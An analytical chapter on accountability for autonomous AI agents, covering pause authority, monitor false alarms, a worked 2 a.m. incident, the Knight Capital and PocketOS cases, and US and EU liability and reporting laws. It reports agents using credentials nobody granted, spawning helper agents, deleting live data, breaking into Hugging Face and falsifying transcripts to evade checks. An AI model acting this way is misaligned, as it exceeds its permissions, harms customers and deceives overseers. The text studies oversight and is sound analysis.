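Jarmak advises, "Assign responsibility only where control exists", but companies sometimes respond to an incident by simply naming a person who will be accountable for the agent. If Brandt, the hosting company's on-call engineer, can see the clinic's files disappearing but has no right to stop the agent, a later inquiry can ask Brandt only why nobody else stopped it. The inquiry would learn nothing about Brandt's judgement from the answer, because Brandt had no choice to make.

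Naming an accountable person before building a stop button also makes it easier to never build one. Management can tell customers that someone is responsible for each agent, and the engineers who could build the button have no new reason to do so. This is Green's objection to human oversight, applied to the power to stop an agent.

Brandt and the colleagues who might complain must all know that Brandt has the right to pause the agent. The stop has to work at night without anyone's help. Brandt also needs enough information to choose sensibly, and must be safe from punishment for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary. If any of these is missing, Brandt will probably call a manager and wait, even if the job description grants the authority to pause.

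Until the company gives Brandt the power to stop the agent, the manager who could have granted that power should answer for its absence. That manager has a choice to defend, and so has every reason to settle the matter before the next incident. There is some merit in holding people accountable before their authority is clear, because a person who expects blame will insist on the power to avoid it, and a company that waits until every decision right is clear may never hold anyone to account. But vague authority works as an excuse only if accountability has to fall on the person nearest the agent, and here it can fall on the manager.

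### The cost of easy stopping

Making an agent easy to stop can lead to needless pauses, and the people who bear the cost may try to silence the monitor. Suppose a company's monitor sends 20 pages a week at its highest urgency level, 19 of them false alarms, and an agent pauses by default unless a team clears the page within 30 minutes. If the teams clear 12 of the false alarms in time, the other seven cause needless pauses. At $50,000 each, those pauses cost $350,000 a week.

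Researchers who lose that much work can ask for a higher threshold, seek an exemption for their own experiment, or press reviewers to clear flags after a quick look. The last is the hardest to detect because the monitor keeps running. It also lowers the monitor's recorded precision, which then seems to justify a higher threshold. OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so similar pressure is likely there too. The company accepted the delays in the months after a public embarrassment, which is weak evidence of what it will accept in a year without one.

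Teams can avoid most of the cost without weakening the monitor. If better records let them clear 17 of the 19 false pages in time, needless pauses fall from seven to two and the weekly cost falls to $100,000. If the experiments also save their progress regularly, so that a pause costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, the weekly cost falls to $10,000. Pausing only the agents involved would save more, though it's risky when agents have been exchanging messages. OpenAI reserves its default for the most severe alerts, which also limits the cost.

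The company also needs a rule about who may change the monitor. Raising a threshold or exempting a workload lets activity continue that would otherwise be flagged, so it should need the same independent approval as a restart. The company should log the reason for each change and test the change on old flags before making it. It should also count the flags that reviewers cleared but later found to be real, because if managers see only the number of needless pauses, every change they make will loosen the monitor.

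If stopping an agent halfway is dangerous, engineers need to define a safe stopping point in advance. A responder can then tell a database agent, for example, to finish the current table and wait, without needing to understand the database.

### One alert at 2 a.m.

Suppose Moreau starts the hosting company's clean-up agent on a Friday evening and goes home. At 02:00 on Saturday, the monitor flags the agent for using a key to the backup service that nobody had given it. The agent has begun to read the backup settings of 40 customers, including the clinic. The company classes this as a critical flag and has already agreed on the following table.

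| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flag real? | Brandt, the on-call storage engineer, or Silva, the on-call security engineer, if Brandt has not answered by 02:10 | 02:30 | Staff treat it as real |
| Should the agent pause? | Brandt or Silva, without asking anyone | 02:30 | The system pauses the agent |
| How far should containment go? | Silva can replace keys and stop related agents. Haddad, the duty manager, decides on anything that interrupts customers' service | 30 minutes after the pause | The system withdraws all the agent's credentials |
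| May the agent restart? | Silva and Haddad must both agree | Noon on Monday for a first decision | The agent stays paused |

Brandt sleeps through the call. The system calls Silva at 02:10, and by 02:20 Silva has found the key in an old script that the agent had opened. Silva can't tell whether Moreau meant the agent to use it, but pauses the agent at 02:21 and leaves that question for the morning. If the company required proof before a pause, Silva would have to try to wake Moreau while the agent went on reading.

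The log shows that the agent had started two other agents and given them the key. Silva stops both and replaces the key, which takes until 02:40. Shutting down the backup service would be safer but would interrupt every customer's nightly backup. That decision belongs to Haddad, who checks the service's own records, sees that none of the agents changed any settings, and leaves the service running.

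If Silva had slept too, the system would have paused the agent at 02:30 and withdrawn its credentials at 03:00. The company should instead pause this agent as soon as the monitor raises a critical flag. Deleting old files can wait until morning, so waiting half an hour before pausing gains the company almost nothing. Waiting makes sense for an experiment if stopping it would cost $50,000.

On Monday Moreau says that the agent was only checking which archives had backups, and asks to have it running again by lunchtime. Okafor, who approved the agent's permissions, agrees. Both know the job better than Haddad does, but Moreau wants it finished and Okafor would prefer that the permissions had been adequate. Silva and Haddad accept that the agent's purpose was harmless but still refuse, because three other scripts contain keys that it could find. They approve a restart on Tuesday, after Okafor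 has removed the keys and a test on copied files has gone well. The agent is limited to one folder for the first day, and the log records who approved the restart and why.

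## Who answers afterwards, inside the organisation and in law

Silva and Haddad could explain every decision they made after the 2 a.m. alert because the hosting company had told them in advance which decisions were theirs. Suppose instead that the alert had gone to a channel nobody watched, and the agent had permanently deleted the clinic's X-rays by morning. The clinic would want to know who answers for the loss. Some philosophers would say that perhaps nobody can, but the hosting company would probably name Brandt, who was on call.

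### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires knowing enough about its behaviour to choose differently. The maker of a lift that follows fixed rules has that knowledge. But a machine that learns can act on rules nobody wrote, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

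Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts stressed the errors of the operators, who had taken the light to mean that the valve was closed.

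Both problems can occur in one incident, since people who can't find anyone in control may settle for whoever was closest.

The usual reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a machine through other kinds of control than control over a single act. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design machines and assign responsibility for them. The owner of a large dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but still decides whether to leave the gate open. At the hosting company, Okafor approved the agent's permissions, somebody chose a monitor that could only flag steps, and somebody decided that one engineer would cover the night. All of them could have predicted that an agent with permission to delete files would eventually delete the wrong one, even though none of them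 could have predicted this deletion.

This spreads responsibility over several people, and each can say that their own part was small. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens, who studies accountability, lists four ways to deal with it: the organisation answers as a whole, its leaders answer for everyone below them, every member answers equally, or each person answers for their own contribution. For the clinic, it is best if the organisation answers as a whole, because the clinic should not have to work out whether Okafor or Brandt was more at fault. Inside the company, it is fairer for each person to answer for their own contribution, as long as the inquiry counts decisions about budgets and permissions as well as what happened at 2 a.m.

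Reviewers can still be at fault. If Brandt had the evidence, time and authority to stop the agent but ignored the alert to finish a film, Brandt should answer for that. Safety investigators often use a substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. A company can measure this by planting test cases in its review queue. If seven of ten colleagues clear a flag like the one Brandt cleared, disciplining Brandt won't protect the next customer, and the manager who designed the queue has more to explain than Brandt does.

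### Whether an unread flag counts as knowledge

If nobody opened the alert, the company may truthfully say that it did not know what the agent was doing, since a company generally knows things through the people who work for it. But legal responsibility often depends on what the company should have known, and an unread alert is good evidence of that.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a notice to an organisation takes effect when it reaches the person handling the matter, or when it would have reached that person if the organisation had kept reasonable routines for passing on significant information. Legislators wrote this rule for business transactions rather than accidents, but it fits the problem well. By that standard, a critical flag left in an unwatched channel from 02:00 would count as notice from about the time a working routine would have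 delivered it.

How much a company knows, or should know, depends on what became of the flag:

| What happened to the flag | What the company can plausibly say | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor stored it and no one was due to read it | Nobody knew | It built a monitor without a reader |
| It reached an inbox and nobody opened it | Nobody knew yet | A reasonable routine would have had someone open it |
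| A reviewer read it and dismissed it | The reviewer misjudged it | An employee knew the facts, if not their meaning |
| Managers muted the alerts because they feared what they would learn | Very little | Courts can treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge |

A flag is weaker evidence when most of the monitor's flags are false alarms. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, only 0.9% of the unfiltered flags were real, so the company could infer little from a flag alone. The clinic would also have to show that someone who opened the flag would probably have recognised the danger in time.

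Courts deciding whether a company was careless sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A precaution is reasonable to expect if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

```
B < P × L
```

Reading the filtered queue in that example took 2.4 hours a day, which costs $240 at $100 an hour. Leaving it unread is careless if reading it would prevent a $100,000 loss more than once every 417 days or so. The unfiltered queue took 84 hours, or $8,400 a day, so reading it in full is worthwhile only if it prevents such a loss at least once about every 12 days. A company with the unfiltered queue could argue that nobody could be expected to read all of it, but a court could then ask why the company had not added a filter.

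Failing to monitor a dangerous activity can itself be careless. This limits the advantage these rules give to a company that doesn't monitor its agents and so has no unread flags for a court to find. In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California alleges that OpenAI both ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company that monitors its agents well and responds promptly can answer both charges.

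### Knight Capital's 97 emails

A 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital is a well-documented case of warnings that nobody acted on. Knight, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was preparing to join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. When orders for the new programme arrived, they activated Power Peg.

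At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of employees. The emails named the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them in the 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one account, but the tool they were watching could not stop orders, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit. Knight also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and one attempted repair removed the new code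 from the seven healthy servers, which gave them the same fault.

A rule for brokers with direct access to the market required Knight to have controls and procedures reasonably designed to manage the risk. The SEC found that Knight did not have them, so it did not have to decide whether 97 unread emails amounted to knowledge. The SEC thought that feeding the emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses, and so could a check by a second technician. It called the violations wilful, but US securities law requires only that a person knows what they are doing for a violation to be wilful, even if they do not know that it breaks a rule.

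The order also avoids shifting the blame onto the technician. The SEC charged the firm and treated the missing second check as the failure. It also faulted the chief executive's annual certificate for stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of certifying that its controls did comply. It criticised Knight for responding to earlier accidents only with changes that would prevent the same accident from recurring. OpenAI's repair of a single server on 5 July 2026 is open to the same criticism.

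Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The payment was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost by trading.

The Knight case is a strong argument for having someone read every automated warning and giving them a procedure for stopping the system, but it is a much weaker guide to how courts will treat agents. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The rule it broke applies to brokers, and nothing equivalent covers companies in general that let an agent run commands. Knight's software also did exactly what its code specified, whereas an agent's developer may be unable to say why it chose one file over another. A company that sets up a monitor to flag dangerous actions is in a worse position than Knight in one respect, because it can't claim that it never meant the flags as warnings,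 as Knight could about its emails.

### Dividing responsibility for the PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion at PocketOS to 24 April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and nothing had warned of it, so nobody had missed a flag. The case is useful because four companies had each made choices that allowed it to happen.

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. The company was using Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed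 deletions, and the volume held live customer data.

| Company | What it controlled | The case against it | The case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Which credentials the agent could find, and its own backups | It kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and its newest separate backup was three months old | Nothing warned it that a token for web domains could delete data |
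| Cursor, the agent product | Which actions needed a person's approval | It advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and they did not stop this one | It did not issue the token or decide what the token could do |
| Anthropic, the model developer | How readily the model acts on a guess | The model deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete | It chose neither the task, the product nor the credentials |
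| Railway, the infrastructure provider | What a token could do, and whether a deletion was final | One request deleted the volume immediately | It offered narrower tokens and later recovered the data |

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it clear which one to choose. The two statements are partly compatible, because a token can be limited to one project and still permit every operation within it.

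Railway seems to have had the easiest way to prevent the loss. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used gave them none. Abdelwahab says Railway extended the 48 hours to that interface within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets his post as admitting some culpability. PocketOS seems to have been the next most able to prevent the loss, partly because it had relied on its provider's backups, which the deletion request also removed from view. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and backup architecture, and says little about his own company's choices. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to live systems, though Crane says PocketOS did not realise the agent had that access.

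Anthropic had the least control over this deletion, but it is the only one of the four that can make the model less likely to guess in every product that uses it. Crane left the question of the model developer's share for a later article.

Crane also quotes what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it said it had broken. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted the volume with a web request. It may therefore have confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover what it had done. Investigators would learn more from Railway's records than from the confession.

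PocketOS's customers, mostly car rental firms, had no part in any of these choices. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, but too late to prevent that day's disruption. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and probably none with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so PocketOS has to answer to them however the four companies divide the fault. It can then try to recover its costs from the other three.

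### What California's AB 316 takes away

If one of those rental firms sued in California, PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic could not defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A state law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. Railway did none of those things in this incident, so the law would not affect it, and it would not need the defence anyway.

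The law is narrower than it sounds, because a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. PocketOS could still argue that Railway's interface was mostly to blame. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Legislators added the passage on permitted evidence after two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that an early version of the bill might exclude relevant evidence about an AI system.

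AB 316 may not have changed much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of nobody who had used the defence successfully. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02. Baker Botts, a law firm, thinks courts would probably have rejected the defence even without AB 316.

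The law does not completely close Matthias's gap either. A defendant may no longer say "the agent did it", but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to Matthias's own argument. Flags weaken this defence, because a company that received three alerts about agents using stray credentials will have trouble calling the fourth case unforeseeable, even if nobody read the alerts. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general already calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* cites legal experts who expect most civil suits to rest on negligence, and who think harm will become easier to call foreseeable as such incidents multiply.

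Laws against hacking leave a wider gap, because they usually require a guilty state of mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether it applies to a company whose agent broke in without instructions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 too, because it is unclear whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly is an offence.

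A lawsuit is already testing AB 316. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" causing access to Hugging Face's systems and cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The earlier warnings are important to the claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so the court may have to consider whether a nonprofit that the agents never attacked can rely on it.

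### Duties to keep logs, oversee agents and report incidents

Lawsuits come after harm, but the EU AI Act sets some duties in advance. Its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The hosting company's clean-up agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, because Anthropic found one of its incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign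 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that let reviewers watch such a system but not stop it would have trouble meeting that duty.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act, in force since July, postponed these duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

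California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply instead to developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act, whose final version closely follows SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. From 2028, SB 315 will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

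| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers it | Deadline | Agents used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national market surveillance authority | A serious incident: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Covered if the use is high-risk, but not testing before release |
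| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful for a model that the company never releases |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered if the incident meets the definition |
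| New York RAISE Act | A large frontier developer, to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, audit duty | A large frontier developer submits to an independent auditor | The calendar, not an incident | Every year from 2028 | Probably only as far as the developer's safety framework covers them |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four kinds require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. Under the law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's July intrusion would therefore count only if the agents' falsified transcripts and evasion of security checks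 fit the fourth kind. An agent's permanent destruction of one clinic's X-rays would clearly not count.

SB 53 partly addresses agents that work inside the company. Large developers must send California summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Their published safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not apply to an agent that runs on a model trained with less, however much access the agent has.

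### Whether any of these laws requires someone to act on a flag

None of these laws specifically requires anyone to read or act on a monitor's flag. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest. An organisation must stop using a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to its instructions. A credible flag could give it that reason. The duty will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

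In California, a large developer can create a legal duty for itself through the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not follow it. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute pause rule into its framework, ignoring a page could breach state law as well as company policy. But a company can avoid this by promising less. An Illinois auditor might also discover that a company routinely ignored its flags, though perhaps a year later.

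Most reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of an incident, so an unread flag can postpone them. If a flag waits six weeks in a backlog before a reviewer opens it and recognises a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline means the state might not learn of the incident until 57 days after the monitor raised the flag. New York's 72-hour deadline would reduce that to 45 days. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the RAISE Act, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a company that is slow to decide also gains time. Regulators could remove this advantage by counting from when a reasonable routine would have brought the flag to someone's attention, as the Uniform Commercial Code does for notices.

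### What people outside the company can demand

The AI laws offer the clinic very little help. Under the EU AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people can ask for an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. Neither right would get the clinic the log of a deletion. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they can't use the state's public records law to read what developers have reported. New York's RAISE Act leaves enforcement to the state and does not let injured people sue under it.

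If the clinic were in the EU, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, would help more. It can treat the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, whether an agent or a person deleted the files. The hosting company would have to tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. The clinic would also have to tell its patients if the loss put them at high risk.

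After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for every trace of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported later that month that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), but that does not give Hugging Face a copy.

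California's investigators went further and subpoenaed OpenAI. Xinhua reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to them more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. Even the subpoena may not have been enough, because Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

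The court orders California seeks in that lawsuit may matter more than the penalties. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, but other ways of counting could produce a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks binding orders to end the practices. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, is broader and seeks court orders against five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

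AI developers can't yet tell how much they may owe. Anthropic warned investors that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents and that the legal framework is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026).

A dental clinic can't issue subpoenas, and a lawsuit over one archive may cost more than the archive was worth. The clinic has the most bargaining power before it signs with the hosting company. It could ask for a contract that requires prompt notice of any agent action affecting its files, a reference number for the action, the log entries about those files, and the name of a manager who must reply to a complaint by a fixed date. It could also ask the company to keep every deleted file recoverable for 30 days. That would cost little, and the clinic could get its X-rays back without proving that anyone was at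 fault.
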